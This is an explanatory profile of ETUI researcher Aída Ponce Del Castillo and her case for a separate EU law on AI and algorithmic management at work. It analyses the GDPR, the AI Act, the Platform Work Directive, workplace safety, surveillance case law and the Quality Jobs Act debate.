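# Aida Ponce Del Castillo on AI regulation and workers' rights

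## Her work at the European Trade Union Institute and the laws it concerns

Aída Ponce Del Castillo is a lawyer and senior researcher at the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI) in Brussels. She studies how governments should regulate new technologies, and since 2017 she has run a project on artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns AI used at work, such as software that screens job applicants, assigns tasks, tracks how fast people work or recommends whom to promote. She argues that European workers need binding rules of their own, because the EU wrote its main law on AI around products and its main law on data around individuals.

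She trained in law, then took a master's degree in bioethics and a European doctorate in law, according to *Aida Ponce Del Castillo*, a profile from the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference. Before working on AI, she headed ETUI's health and safety unit and coordinated the workers' group on the committee that advises the European Commission on safety and health at work. European Sources Online's *Ponce, Aïda* lists two of her earlier briefs, one from 2011 on how the EU should trace nanomaterials (substances engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre) and one from 2015 on the proposed EU–US trade agreement, which she thought could weaken safety protection. Her later work on AI draws on her health and safety background, especially the practice of assessing a hazard before anyone is exposed to it.

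She now works in ETUI's Foresight Unit, which studies future challenges for work, especially climate adaptation and new technologies. She has also sat on a Belgian committee for the national plan on AI and on two working parties of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. One covers AI governance, and the other biotechnology, nanotechnology and "converging" technologies. Her OECD profile, *Aida Ponce*, also lists her in an expert group on AI risk and accountability and identifies her as a trade union stakeholder.

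### The institute and the unions behind it

ETUI is the research and training centre of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). According to ETUC's *Organisation and people*, the confederation brings together ten European industry federations and 94 national union confederations from 42 countries. It lobbies the EU institutions and negotiates with the European employers' organisations. Its Executive Committee, made up of representatives of the member unions, adopts common positions and decides who negotiates and with what mandate.

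ETUI took its present form in 2005, when three older union bodies for research, education and technical work merged. It publishes research and runs courses for trade unionists. ETUC calls the institute independent, and it is independent in that its researchers can publish without a vote of the unions. But it is not neutral between unions and employers, and does not claim to be. OSE, a partner organisation, says in *European Trade Union Institute* that ETUI places its expertise in the service of workers' interests at European level.

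Part of ETUI's money comes from the European Union. ETUI's *About us* acknowledges this and states that the views in its publications are the authors' alone and do not necessarily reflect those of the EU or ETUI. Ponce Del Castillo's 2020 brief carried a similar notice, which also covered the members of ETUI's general assembly. She can therefore attack a Commission proposal in a publication that the EU helps to pay for, and can ask for a law without committing ETUC to her wording. Even when she and ETUC want the same thing, as they do with a separate directive on AI at work, her argument as a researcher is distinct from the position that the unions adopted through their own procedures.

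### Writings from 2018 to 2026

Her first ETUI brief on AI, *Artificial intelligence* (2018), described AI's effects on how companies organise work. She introduced "AI literacy" in it, by which she means a worker's ability to judge critically what AI does to their job, beyond the skill of operating it. *Labour in the age of AI* followed in February 2020, while the Commission was still preparing its policy paper on AI, and she worked from a leaked version of that paper. She argued for legislation over ethics guidelines and named seven matters that legislation should cover, from privacy to AI literacy.

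In 2020 she thought updating existing laws could be enough. The Commission then proposed the AI Act, and in *The AI Regulation* (2021) she called for a separate directive on AI in employment. In 2022 she and Diego Naranjo published a brief on the draft law for platform workers, the people who get their jobs through apps such as Uber.

The largest item is a book she edited, *Artificial intelligence, labour and society* (2024). It grew out of ETUI's training courses for trade unionists and "AI Talks", a series of monthly online conversations with academics that she started alongside the courses. In the foreword, she addresses the general public and the labour movement, and expects the labour movement to benefit most. She says she hopes that well-informed people will have more agency over what AI does to them.

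The book has 20 chapters by 23 authors, in five parts: AI in society, global and environmental perspectives, technology, law, and labour. Helga Nowotny writes on predictive algorithms and power, Benedetta Brevini on AI's environmental harms, and Frank Pasquale on software that attributes emotions to workers. The labour part includes chapters on social dialogue in France, collective bargaining in Italy and Spain, and union influence over algorithmic systems in Sweden. Ponce Del Castillo wrote the opening chapter alone and co-wrote one on monitoring and surveillance with Michele Molè and another on risks and working conditions with Vincent Mandinaud.

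Her opening chapter is about when to regulate a new technology. Lawmakers who act early can correct it cheaply, but they do not yet know what it will do. If they wait until they know, correction is slow and expensive. Measuring exposure and keeping it below an acceptable level, the usual way of controlling risk, requires data that nobody has for a new technology. She therefore wants lawmakers to make their first intervention earlier, based on two principles. The first is precaution, which is already part of EU environmental law and permits protective measures while the science is still uncertain. The second is that a human must remain in control.

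Four cases support the second principle. In Britain in 2020, an algorithm used teachers' rankings and schools' past results to grade school-leavers, and tens of thousands got lower grades than they expected. The Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused some 26,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, with the help of algorithms that treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. French officials did not involve the land surveyors who knew the work when they built a tool to find undeclared swimming pools in mapping data. In Serbia, 34,686 people lost social benefits after the government centralised welfare records in a new system. Social workers could not amend the system's data or override its decisions.

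These serious failures make a good case for keeping people with real authority inside such systems. They are less direct evidence about work, because all four come from public administration, none shows an employer using AI to manage staff, and she says that some of the algorithms were not AI. The workers who appear in them are teachers, surveyors and social workers whose judgement the software pushed aside.

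Since the book came out, she has mostly written shorter pieces. In a technical brief announced in November 2025 (ETUI, 2025), she comments on a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Her articles for a general audience in the online magazine Social Europe include one on the legal and surveillance risks of AI transcription tools and others opposing the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments to EU data and AI laws. In *China's DeepSeek Is Changing the AI Race* (2025), she argues that the success of a cheap Chinese model is a reason for Europe to keep its AI rules strong instead of diluting them to compete. She has also written about data centres and the independence of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

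### Three laws

The EU legislates mainly through regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state, in the same words. A directive sets a result that member states must achieve and a deadline for writing it into national law, so the details vary by country. In social policy, the EU treaties provide for directives that set minimum requirements, which countries may exceed. The separate EU law on AI at work that she is asking for would therefore naturally be a directive.

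The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Whoever decides why and how to process the data is the "controller", which at work is normally the employer. A controller must have a lawful basis for processing, state a purpose and keep to it, collect only the data that purpose requires, and be able to show that it complies. Article 15 gives people the right to find out what data a controller holds about them and how it uses that data. Article 22 gives them the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

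Only Article 88 of the GDPR deals specifically with employment, and it mainly allows member states to adopt more specific rules. The idea of separate data rules for workers is older than the debate about AI. Ponce Del Castillo recalls in her 2020 brief that Article 88 was once supposed to be a law of its own, until the Commission decided against it.

The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, is also a regulation. It covers AI systems and imposes stricter duties on those judged to pose greater risk. It bans a few practices, including the use of AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems are lawful if they meet specific requirements. They include many of the tools that matter to workers: those that filter job applications, inform decisions on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or monitor and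 evaluate performance.

The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. Most of the duties fall on providers. Ponce Del Castillo and her co-author Simon Taes point out in their Cambridge University Press chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Law*, that most employers are deployers. An employer must still tell workers and their representatives before it starts to use a high-risk system on them. The Act also lets the EU and its member states keep or introduce laws that are more favourable to workers. Without that clause, a separate directive would be much harder to defend.

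The third law is the Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024 and member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026. Ponce Del Castillo and Taes call it the first EU labour law to regulate automated monitoring and decision-making. It makes it easier for people who work through platforms to establish that they are employees, by creating a legal presumption of employment that the platform can rebut. It also limits how platforms use software. They may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, and they must disclose their automated systems, have humans oversee the systems' effects, explain individual decisions, and review them on request. They must also assess the risks of accidents and psychological strain.

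If an algorithm suspends a delivery rider's account, the rider can ask for the data behind the suspension under the GDPR. The rider can also contest the suspension under the GDPR if no human took part in it. The AI Act sets requirements for the company that built the system and some for the platform that runs it. The Platform Work Directive requires the platform to explain the decision and review it. A warehouse worker whose employer uses similar software to rank and discipline staff can rely on the GDPR and the AI Act, but not on the Platform Work Directive.

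### Subordination

Ponce Del Castillo's case for giving workers more protection than other people whose data a company holds starts from the legal nature of employment. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, lists the signs of an employment relationship in a 2006 recommendation. Two prominent signs are that a person works under another's instructions and control, and that the person is paid for it. The EU's Court of Justice used much the same test in the 1986 *Lawrie-Blum* case, which defined the relationship as one in which someone performs services for a time, for and under the direction of another, in return for remuneration. Lawyers call the worker's position subordination, meaning that the worker has agreed by contract to take orders. The term implies nothing about the worker's ability or standing.

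The employment contract gives the employer the power to direct the work, monitor it and discipline the person who does it. Algorithmic management uses software and workers' data to exercise or support all of these powers. Ponce Del Castillo and Taes take their definition from her 2022 brief with Naranjo. It covers systems that plan and allocate tasks, set pay per task, monitor and nudge workers, compare their performance with a predicted time, and penalise them, for example by closing an account. Her 2020 brief includes an example that combines several of these functions. The journalist Colin Lecher reported in 2019 that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and could generate warnings and terminations without input from a supervisor.

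A worker who objects to a tracker is objecting to an instruction from someone who also decides on their pay and their future in the job, whereas a consumer who dislikes how an app treats their data can usually delete it. Individual rights are less useful to the worker, because using them can put that pay or job at risk. Labour law has long tried to make up for this by setting minimum conditions that no contract can undercut, such as limits on working time, and by letting workers act together through unions, collective agreements and the right to information and consultation in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. More than fifteen EU directives deal with that last right. In 2020 ETUC and the European employers' organisations also signed a framework agreement on digitalisation that commits both sides to keeping humans in control of AI, though Ponce Del Castillo and Taes note that it has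 no mechanism for settling conflicts between its principles.

All of this existed before the AI Act, which makes subordination a weaker premise for a new law than it may look. Every employer has authority over its staff, with or without software, and labour law already limits that authority. Anyone arguing from subordination to a new law has to show that software changes the balance in ways the old protections miss. Ponce Del Castillo and Taes offer two such changes. Monitoring can go well beyond what any human manager could watch, and the opacity of the systems can hide both their purpose and their errors. They also insist that people still choose the data and set the parameters behind every such system. This keeps responsibility with the employer, as they intend, but a critic could reply that if the employer remains responsible, existing labour law can already hold it to account.

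## Why she wants a separate law on AI at work

When Ponce Del Castillo wrote her February 2020 brief, the Commission was considering five ways to govern AI, from voluntary labels to binding requirements for high-risk uses. She argued that only binding law would protect workers, and began by criticizing the alternatives.

### Guidelines, codes and standards

By then governments, companies and international bodies had published about 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, including one from the Commission's expert group. She found them too general to help with workers' everyday problems. They also differ on which principles come first and how to resolve conflicts between them. A company can sign up to them without changing anything, a practice known as "ethics washing".

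Codes of conduct have the same weakness, and she had an example from her earlier field. In 2008 the Commission issued a code for research in nanoscience and nanotechnology, addressed to member states, employers, research funders and researchers. The code was voluntary and consisted of principles. It did not deal with the technology's risks, set performance standards or provide for evaluation, and the Commission never followed it up. Drawing on Auplat's 2012 analysis, she concludes that nobody can tell whether the code worked.

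A code that nobody can evaluate may still have changed what some laboratories did, so this finding does not show that the code failed. But such a code would be of little use to a worker in a dispute. She also cites a 2011 finding that no one had yet won a lawsuit against a company for breaking its own code.

She accepts standards for technical matters but objects to standards on ethics or wellbeing, which the engineers' association IEEE was drafting in 14 working groups. Taking part requires expertise, money and knowledge of how the standards bodies work, and the few people who take part settle questions that she thinks belong to a legislature. Her objection matters more now than in 2020 because the AI Act relies on standards. A system that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

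### Precaution against "innovation"

Ponce Del Castillo already favoured precaution in her 2020 brief, and she developed the idea at length in her 2024 book. In the brief, she contrasted it with the rival "innovation principle", which the Commission described in 2019 as a tool for designing legislation so that innovation can flourish. She traces the term to the European Risk Forum, a lobby platform for the chemical, tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and to a letter that twelve chief executives sent to the EU's leaders in 2013. She points out that the principle has no basis in the treaties. In her account, companies use it to keep products on the market with few restrictions, and to claim during impact assessments that a new rule would harm innovation.

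This history explains her distrust, but it does not settle whether the principle is bad. Lawmakers have good reason to count lost innovation as a drawback of regulation. She also has to stretch precaution somewhat to fit her purpose, since the treaty article she relies on is about the environment. The analogy works best where software may damage workers' health, because employers already have to assess such risks in advance. It works less well for an unfair appraisal or a loss of privacy, where people mostly disagree about what is acceptable and more research would not help much.

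### The seven matters

The brief lists seven matters that a law should cover:

1. Privacy: workers can find out how their employer analyses, stores and shares their data.
2. Surveillance: employers justify monitoring case by case and discuss its limits.
3. Purpose: workers learn what an algorithm is for, which its code may not reveal.
4. Explanation: a worker can understand an automated decision and challenge it.
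5. Safety: robots and other machines respect the physical needs of the people beside them.
6. Autonomy: the worker makes the final decision, using the machine's output.
7. AI literacy: workers can judge critically what AI does to their jobs.

Ponce Del Castillo's third and least familiar argument is that even if Uber's algorithms were fair and transparent, the company could still treat drivers as commodities through its business model. An inspector who checked only the software would miss this problem.

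### From updating old laws to asking for a new one

In 2020 she expected the EU to regulate AI at work by amending existing laws. She reviewed the EU's rules on product safety, machinery, medical devices, radio equipment, work equipment, liability, data protection and cybersecurity, looking for places where AI had made them outdated. The product safety rules, for instance, required an assessment only when a product went on sale, though a product that learns may behave differently a year later. She also wanted the EU to revise Article 88 of the GDPR, which covers employment, or the European data protection authorities to issue guidelines that would widen its scope.

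The EU has since carried out much of the product half of this programme, but it has not rewritten Article 88. It replaced its machinery and general product safety rules in 2023, and in 2024 it adopted a new liability directive that treats software as a product.

Ponce Del Castillo's position changed in 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. She said the proposal did not address what is specific about AI in employment, and that an "ad hoc directive" was therefore needed. She objected that the Commission had concentrated on high-risk applications, so that most uses of AI would face no evaluation and were "de facto authorised". Providers of high-risk applications would check their own compliance. She thought this favoured technology companies over the people the law should protect.

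These complaints stem from an objection to the Commission's decision to model the Act on EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a product against set requirements before selling it. That suits a lift or a toy, which does much the same thing wherever it is used, but the effect of a performance tracker depends on the employer, who may use the same figures to offer training or to choose whom to dismiss. In a 2022 article, Ponce Del Castillo noted that the proposal mentioned employment only in an annex listing high-risk systems. She asked that employers assess a system's risks before using it and that workers' representatives help decide how serious those risks were. She thought lawmakers could amend the proposal or add separate rules for the workplace, but doubted that amendments would be enough.

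She also had an argument from the EU treaties, which ETUC (2022) spelled out. The Commission had based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws for the single market but excludes provisions on the rights and interests of employees. Article 153 covers working conditions. On this view, no amendments by the Parliament could have turned the AI Act into a proper labour law.

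### What the final Act gave workers

The AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, before any change by the Digital Omnibus, met some of these criticisms. Article 5 bans systems that infer workers' emotions, but the Commission reads the ban as covering only those that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. That leaves out software that infers an employee's mood from the text of emails.

Article 26(7) of the AI Act, which was not in the 2021 proposal, requires employers to tell workers about a high-risk system but not to consult them. Recital 92 mentions consultation, but recitals only explain the articles and create no obligations of their own. The recital leaves existing duties to consult unchanged. The main one comes from a 2002 directive, which member states may apply either to companies with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20, so smaller workplaces can fall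 outside it.

Article 2(11) of the Act allows laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. This addresses ETUC's 2022 warning that the Act might make national rules on health and safety or worker participation unlawful if they restricted the use of AI.

The Act did not meet her demands on self-assessment. Under Article 43, providers of employment systems check their own conformity, with no outside body involved. Authorities can demand the documentation and impose fines, but only later and only if they investigate. The Act also lacks the risk assessment by employers that she wanted. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system, but these are mostly public bodies and private companies that provide public services. An ordinary private employer using AI to manage staff is exempt.

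Her claim that most uses are "de facto authorised" is fair for AI in general but less so for employment, where the high-risk list is broad and covers much of what worries her. The list does not cover software that falls outside the Act's definition of AI, task allocation that is not based on a person's behaviour or traits, or some tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. These are still subject to the GDPR and to the laws on discrimination and safety at work.

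### One example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a logistics company buys a tool that ranks applications. It receives 600, and a recruiter reads the top 50.

The tool is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The exception for minor tasks excludes systems that profile people, as this one does. So the provider must manage the tool's risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation and instructions, ensure that it logs its operations, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The provider then certifies its own compliance, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

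The company has to follow the tool's instructions, assign a trained person with real authority to oversee it, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. Under the GDPR, the company will probably also have to assess the risks to applicants' data.

The applicants learn that the company is using such a system on them. They can ask for their data and an explanation, complain to an authority, and sue for discrimination if they can show it. Article 22 of the GDPR may also apply to the 550 whose applications nobody read, depending on whether any human took a real part in rejecting them.

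The annex to the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) gives the most detailed outline of what a directive could add. Job applicants would get information about the system when they apply. The employer could not process data on their emotional or psychological state, or infer such things as their health or religion. A human would have to make every hiring decision, and the decision would be open to human review.

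If a rejection counts as such a decision, someone at the company must now decide on the 550 applications, although the company bought the software so that staff wouldn't have to read them. Parliament says that human oversight must be more than a formality, but does not say how much attention it requires. A recruiter could approve all 550 rejections with one click under a loose reading, while a strict reading would remove most of the tool's savings.

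The company's existing staff would not necessarily have a say in the purchase either. Parliament recommends consultation on systems that directly affect workers' pay, evaluation, working arrangements, tasks or hours, but does not list recruitment.

### From the unions to the Quality Jobs Act

ETUC's Executive Committee made the directive official union policy on 6 December 2022. The text cites her 2018 and 2020 briefs as evidence and takes its passage on AI literacy almost word for word from her 2022 article. It also cites proposals by the lawyer Jeremias Adams-Prassl and colleagues.

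The unions wanted the directive to cover algorithmic systems whether or not they use AI. Employers would have to assess a system's effects on working conditions before introducing it and periodically afterwards. They would have to pay for outside experts to advise workers' representatives. The resolution would also prohibit fully automated decisions that affect the employment relationship.

Three years later, on 17 December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law on algorithmic management for all workers. Its main reason was that the Platform Work Directive gives platform workers protections that other workers lack. The annex has some counterpart to each of Ponce Del Castillo's seven matters, although it reduces AI literacy to training and support.

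Parliament asked that the proposal depend on the results of an impact assessment, including a "Competitiveness and SME test" (SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises). The same resolution endorses the precautionary principle, but she warned in 2020 that industry would claim at the impact assessment stage that rules harm innovation. Parliament also cannot propose the law itself, because only the Commission has the right to propose EU laws.

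The European Commission plans to address AI at work through the Quality Jobs Act, a wider initiative that also covers safety at work, subcontracting and enforcement. It opened a first consultation of the social partners on 4 December 2025 and planned a proposal for the end of 2026. In reply, ETUC (2026) asked for binding legislation on six topics, including algorithmic management. A second consultation closed on 28 September 2026. While it was still open, DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* reported that the Commission had not confirmed whether there would be one directive or several instruments. Agence Europe had reported at the start of the process that some parts might not be legislation.

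At the start of December 2026, the Commission had still not published the text of the Act. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) wrote in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* on 30 November that the responsible Commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped it would be adopted early in December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. The next day, 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters. According to the builders' federation EFBWW, they made demands about subcontracting, labour agencies and inspections, older grievances that compete with AI for attention even among unions. The three federations behind the rally will judge the Act on subcontracting and labour agencies.

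In Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026), Susanna Salovaara, who heads the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, also says she fears that the political climate will weaken the rules. The deadline for writing the Platform Work Directive into national law was 2 December. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively".

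### Is there a gap to fill?

It is uncertain how many people a directive would help. Aloisi and De Stefano report that 42 per cent of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in a Eurobarometer survey of October 2026 said they used AI or algorithmic management. This figure, which now circulates, is a share of companies. The survey left out large companies, and a company that uses AI only to write advertisements could presumably answer yes. The European Parliament cites a better guide to how many workers are affected, the European Working Conditions Survey of 2024. In that survey, 26.5 per cent of workers had their performance monitored by a computer program and 27.4 per cent got tasks through a computer system. These groups surely overlap, so adding the two figures would overstate the total.

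Employers who oppose a directive reply that the law already covers these people. EU law prohibits discrimination in hiring and dismissal, whether a manager or a program is responsible. A 1989 directive obliges employers to assess every risk to health and safety, including those from software. The GDPR governs the use of personal data, and the 2002 directive provides for consultation in larger workplaces. The AI Act is not yet fully in force, and these employers see no reason to legislate again before anyone has seen how the Act works. The European Parliament itself concedes that existing laws help to prevent some of the risks, and it wants any new law to avoid overlap.

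Existing laws do leave gaps. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) notes that the platform directive's safeguards apply only to people working for platforms. The AI Act does not cover software that falls outside its definition of AI. Aloisi and De Stefano add that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

Some of what looks like missing law may be existing law that nobody enforces, and this more modest version of the employers' case is harder to dismiss. The GDPR already obliges employers to tell people how their data is used. Yet fewer than half of the workers in a survey cited by the European Parliament said their employer had told them about the digital technologies it used, and only 18 per cent had received a detailed explanation. Ponce Del Castillo wrote in 2022 that the GDPR's potential to protect workers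 was "not yet used to the full". A directive would add rights to those that many workers already do not use, so its value depends heavily on labour inspectors and protection from retaliation, both of which Parliament included.

Some employers object to the rules being made in Brussels. In *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*, Lilliehöök presents the position of the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, which wants the Quality Jobs Act to focus on simplification, competitiveness and respect for national labour market models. Swedish unions and employers settle by agreement much of what other countries set by law. A directive with minimum standards can leave room for such agreements, as Parliament recommends, but it would still impose minimums that Swedish unions and employers had not negotiated.

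### Consultation without a veto

Critics on the left worry that a directive would give workers too little. They argue that participation is symbolic if an employer can listen to the workers' representatives and then install the system anyway. Aloisi and De Stefano, who support new EU rules, come close to this view. They write that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before it is installed, and that collective bargaining should cover both whether to introduce a system and how to design it.

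In 2020 Ponce Del Castillo wanted unions "at the negotiating table", and in 2022 she wanted representatives to help rate the risks and choose the remedies, but she has not asked for a general veto. ETUC goes further on surveillance. It would prohibit algorithmic monitoring unless the employer proves a justified interest and reaches an agreement with the union or the workers' representatives, which amounts to a veto. Parliament recommends only consultation.

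The evidence that consultation can work without a veto is thin but encouraging. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms is a very small sample, and Germany is an unusual place to test this because its works councils have a right of co-determination over technology that monitors staff. An employer who cannot reach agreement with them has to go to a conciliation board. Managers may listen more carefully when workers can delay the project, so the same consultation could well achieve less in a country without that right.

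A stronger right would also be harder to pass. Parliament based its request on the treaty provisions for working conditions and data protection, which require only a qualified majority of governments. Co-determination falls under a different part of Article 153, which requires unanimity. A veto over workplace software would probably count as co-determination, in which case a single government could block it.

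## Health, safety and surveillance where AI is used at work

Ponce Del Castillo's proposals need the fewest new principles in workplace safety, because the 1989 safety directive already requires employers to remove hazards where they can, reduce those that remain and consult workers throughout. She wants employers to treat AI as a hazard that can injure people or make them ill, and to start following these steps before anyone works with it.

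### Assessing a system before anyone uses it

Ponce Del Castillo and Taes want the employer's assessment to cover physical and ergonomic hazards, psychological strain, cybersecurity, errors and misuse, discrimination, privacy and loss of autonomy. The employer would also have to check that the system is proportionate to its purpose, a test from data protection law that a safety inspector would not normally apply. Workers' representatives would help develop the assessment method.

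When a warehouse plans to use software to set each picker's pace, someone has to ask whether the pace will strain backs or eat into breaks, whether the software learned it from an unusually fast month, who can slow it down, and what happens to a picker who is pregnant or recovering from an injury. The pickers can answer some of this better than the vendor can. Ponce Del Castillo compares workers' representatives to the pilots in a 1996 NASA report on cockpit automation, which credited humans with picking out signals from noise. She thinks representatives are similarly good at noticing small signs that something is going wrong.

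The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other civil society groups, has asked for explicit guidance on how the 1989 directive applies when employers introduce AI. Guidance would help if the problem is that employers do not know how to carry out a duty they already have. *Artificial intelligence for worker management*, from the EU's agency for safety and health at work (EU-OSHA), recommends "prevention through design", meaning that developers deal with hazards while they are still building the system. But most employers buy their software, so their safety representatives may never meet the people who could change it.

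An assessment before use can catch only the hazards that somebody foresees. IFOW, a British research institute on the future of work, points out that safety rules usually assume that machines have predictable uses, but AI systems can behave in ways nobody specified. A vendor's update may also change how the software ranks staff without the employer realising.

In *Governing AI at Work*, an essay in a 2025 KU Leuven volume, Ponce Del Castillo asks employers and regulators to make foresight a continuing process instead of a single exercise. She asks them to watch three trends: AI agents, which pursue a goal without step-by-step programming; software that reads or predicts emotions; and the combination of AI with other technologies, such as devices that record brain activity. She also proposes real-time incident reporting and early-warning systems, built on existing databases of AI failures,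 to complement consultation with workers.

She notes that reported incidents have risen since 2020, and steeply in 2024. But more people were using AI and looking out for its failures, so the rise does not show that any given system became more dangerous. Incident reports also capture sudden failures better than slow harm. Someone will probably file a report if a robot hits a worker, but may not if a worker develops a bad back after two years of working slightly too fast. Workers will also hesitate to report a system that rates them unless the law protects them from retaliation.

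### Cobots, exoskeletons and wearables

In her 2020 brief, Ponce Del Castillo wrote that three kinds of equipment could bring new risks when combined with AI: cobots, which are robots that work directly alongside a person; exoskeletons, which are frames worn to support the back or limbs; and wearables, which include wristbands and other sensors. She wanted rules requiring robots to detect people, keep to a defined workspace and avoid collisions, and requiring companies to use workers' feedback to adapt the robots. She also warned of ergonomic problems, psychological strain and loss of autonomy, but did not estimate how common these were.

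Machines can injure workers by moving unexpectedly, often because they misinterpret sensor data or because their developers trained them on faulty data or set their parameters badly. *Artificial intelligence in Industry 4.0* (2024), an ETUI report, warns that linking factory equipment to information networks also exposes it to cyberattacks that can endanger workers.

Ponce Del Castillo and Taes use the term "technostress" for the psychological effects. Researchers divide it into five sources of strain: technology that makes people work faster or longer, intrudes on their home life, seems too complex to them, threatens their job, or keeps changing. The term dates from 1984 and covers email as well as algorithmic management, so evidence of technostress in general shows little about how much a particular AI system adds.

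In 2020, Ponce Del Castillo questioned whether the 2006 Machinery Directive could deal with robots that share a workspace with people, or with connected systems that interact. Its replacement, Regulation 2023/1230, applies from January 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess risks that arise after sale because a machine's behaviour evolves. They will also have to minimise operators' fatigue and physical and psychological stress, and adapt protection against moving parts to spaces that people and machines share. The regulation also covers cybersecurity and software updates that change what a machine does.

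This meets much of her criticism of the machinery rules, but it binds manufacturers, who can only plan for the intended conditions of use. A manufacturer can limit the speed of a robot arm, while the employer decides how many hours someone works beside it. An app that plans shifts falls outside the rules because it is not a machine. The directive on work equipment binds employers, who must consider working conditions and hazards when they choose equipment, but the EU has not rewritten it for AI. Platform workers have a more specific safeguard in Article 12 of the Platform Work Directive, which forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health.

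### Autonomy, tacit knowledge and AI literacy

Ponce Del Castillo treats control over one's own work as partly a matter of health, as does the ETUI report on Industry 4.0. Her model again comes from aviation. According to the NASA report, pilots remain responsible for the flight and must therefore take an active part, understand what the automation is doing and be able to monitor it. She wants the same for workers. Someone who only approves a machine's suggestions all day is responsible for the result but has little influence on it.

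She also wants to protect tacit knowledge, the know-how that people build up through years of practice and cannot fully write down, such as a technician's ability to hear that a bearing is about to fail. In 2020 she thought that boosting workers' autonomy included helping to transfer this knowledge into the machine, but in the later chapter with Taes she argues that it should not be taken away from workers and transferred to a machine.

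The later position makes more sense for a trade union researcher, because a company can replace a technician more easily once it has copied what the technician knows. Taken literally, though, that position would also stop a factory from building an experienced fitter's warnings into a robot's safety limits. Whether the technician consents and gets a share of the gains probably matters more than whether the company copies any knowledge.

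AI literacy is supposed to help workers keep control by teaching them when a system is reliable, how it might change their role and what new risks to raise with their representatives. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required providers and employers to take measures towards sufficient AI literacy among their staff, but the Digital Omnibus weakens this duty. Training is also of limited use to workers who can't act on what they learn, such as a nurse who recognises a bad recommendation but lacks the permission or time to ignore it.

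### Monitoring and surveillance

Many AI safety tools work by collecting data about workers. A wristband that warns of heat stress, for example, also records its wearer's pulse, and the employer may use that data for other purposes. In their 2024 chapter, Ponce Del Castillo and Michele Molè argue that the law should distinguish between monitoring workers and putting them under surveillance.

They accept monitoring as part of the employer's ordinary authority and call it an "open" clause of the employment contract, because the contract rarely specifies how closely the employer may monitor workers. They define surveillance by "three Is": it is intrusive, invisible to the worker and intensive in the data it collects. Their examples include tools that record posture, sleep, mood, the contents of emails and brain activity.

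Their legal argument relies on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, has often accepted monitoring that protects the employer's property. It allowed video evidence against shop assistants who stole (*Köpke*, *López Ribalda*) and GPS tracking in a company car (*Florindo*). It found violations where employers secretly monitored phone calls (*Halford*) or email and internet use (*Copland*), read an employee's private messages (*Bărbulescu*), or filmed lecturers while they taught (*Antović and Mirković*).

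Ponce Del Castillo and Molè want the Court to apply two tests to newer tools. The suitability test requires the employer's tool to achieve its purpose. They doubt, for instance, that anyone could prove that counting how often people look away from a screen measures their productivity. The least intrusive means test requires the employer to choose the effective option that does the least harm to workers' rights. They expect most surveillance to fail these tests and conclude that the law should define it as a prohibited practice.

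The case law supports less than that. As they acknowledge, the Strasbourg court has not yet ruled on data-intensive surveillance at work. Their best support for the two tests comes from the dissenting judges in *Florindo*, where the majority accepted the GPS tracking. The outcomes they describe also depend heavily on the employer's reasons for monitoring, whereas the three Is describe how the monitoring is done. Because they define surveillance partly as unnecessary monitoring, a ban follows almost automatically, and the dispute would then be over which tools count as surveillance.

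Intrusiveness and intensity are matters of degree, so that dispute would be hard to settle. For example, a camera that watches a lorry driver's eyes for signs of fatigue is intrusive and collects data throughout the shift, but the driver knows it is there and it may prevent a crash. The AI Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, so the ban on emotion recognition does not apply. The two tests are more useful here than the label because they would require the employer to show that the camera prevents crashes and to explain why shorter shifts would not work as well.

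Ponce Del Castillo (2026) noted in her conference slides, *Rethinking the governance of algorithmic management*, that algorithmic management often intensifies existing forms of monitoring and managerial control. That sounds like a difference of degree, which is harder to turn into a legal boundary than the "structural difference" she and Molè described earlier.

Data protection authorities have punished excessive monitoring without a separate legal category for it. German authorities fined H&M about €35 million. The Italian authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it had not properly told couriers how its rating system worked. Technical analysis showed that Foodinho's app also tracked couriers' location continuously and gave them a hidden score. The French authority investigated Amazon's practice of recording when warehouse workers put away an item in less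 than 1.25 seconds or stored nothing for ten minutes. (The chapter's figure of €170 million is the fine requested, not the final outcome.) A ban would spare workers from having to prove each time that monitoring is excessive, but these cases weaken the claim that the law is ineffective without one.

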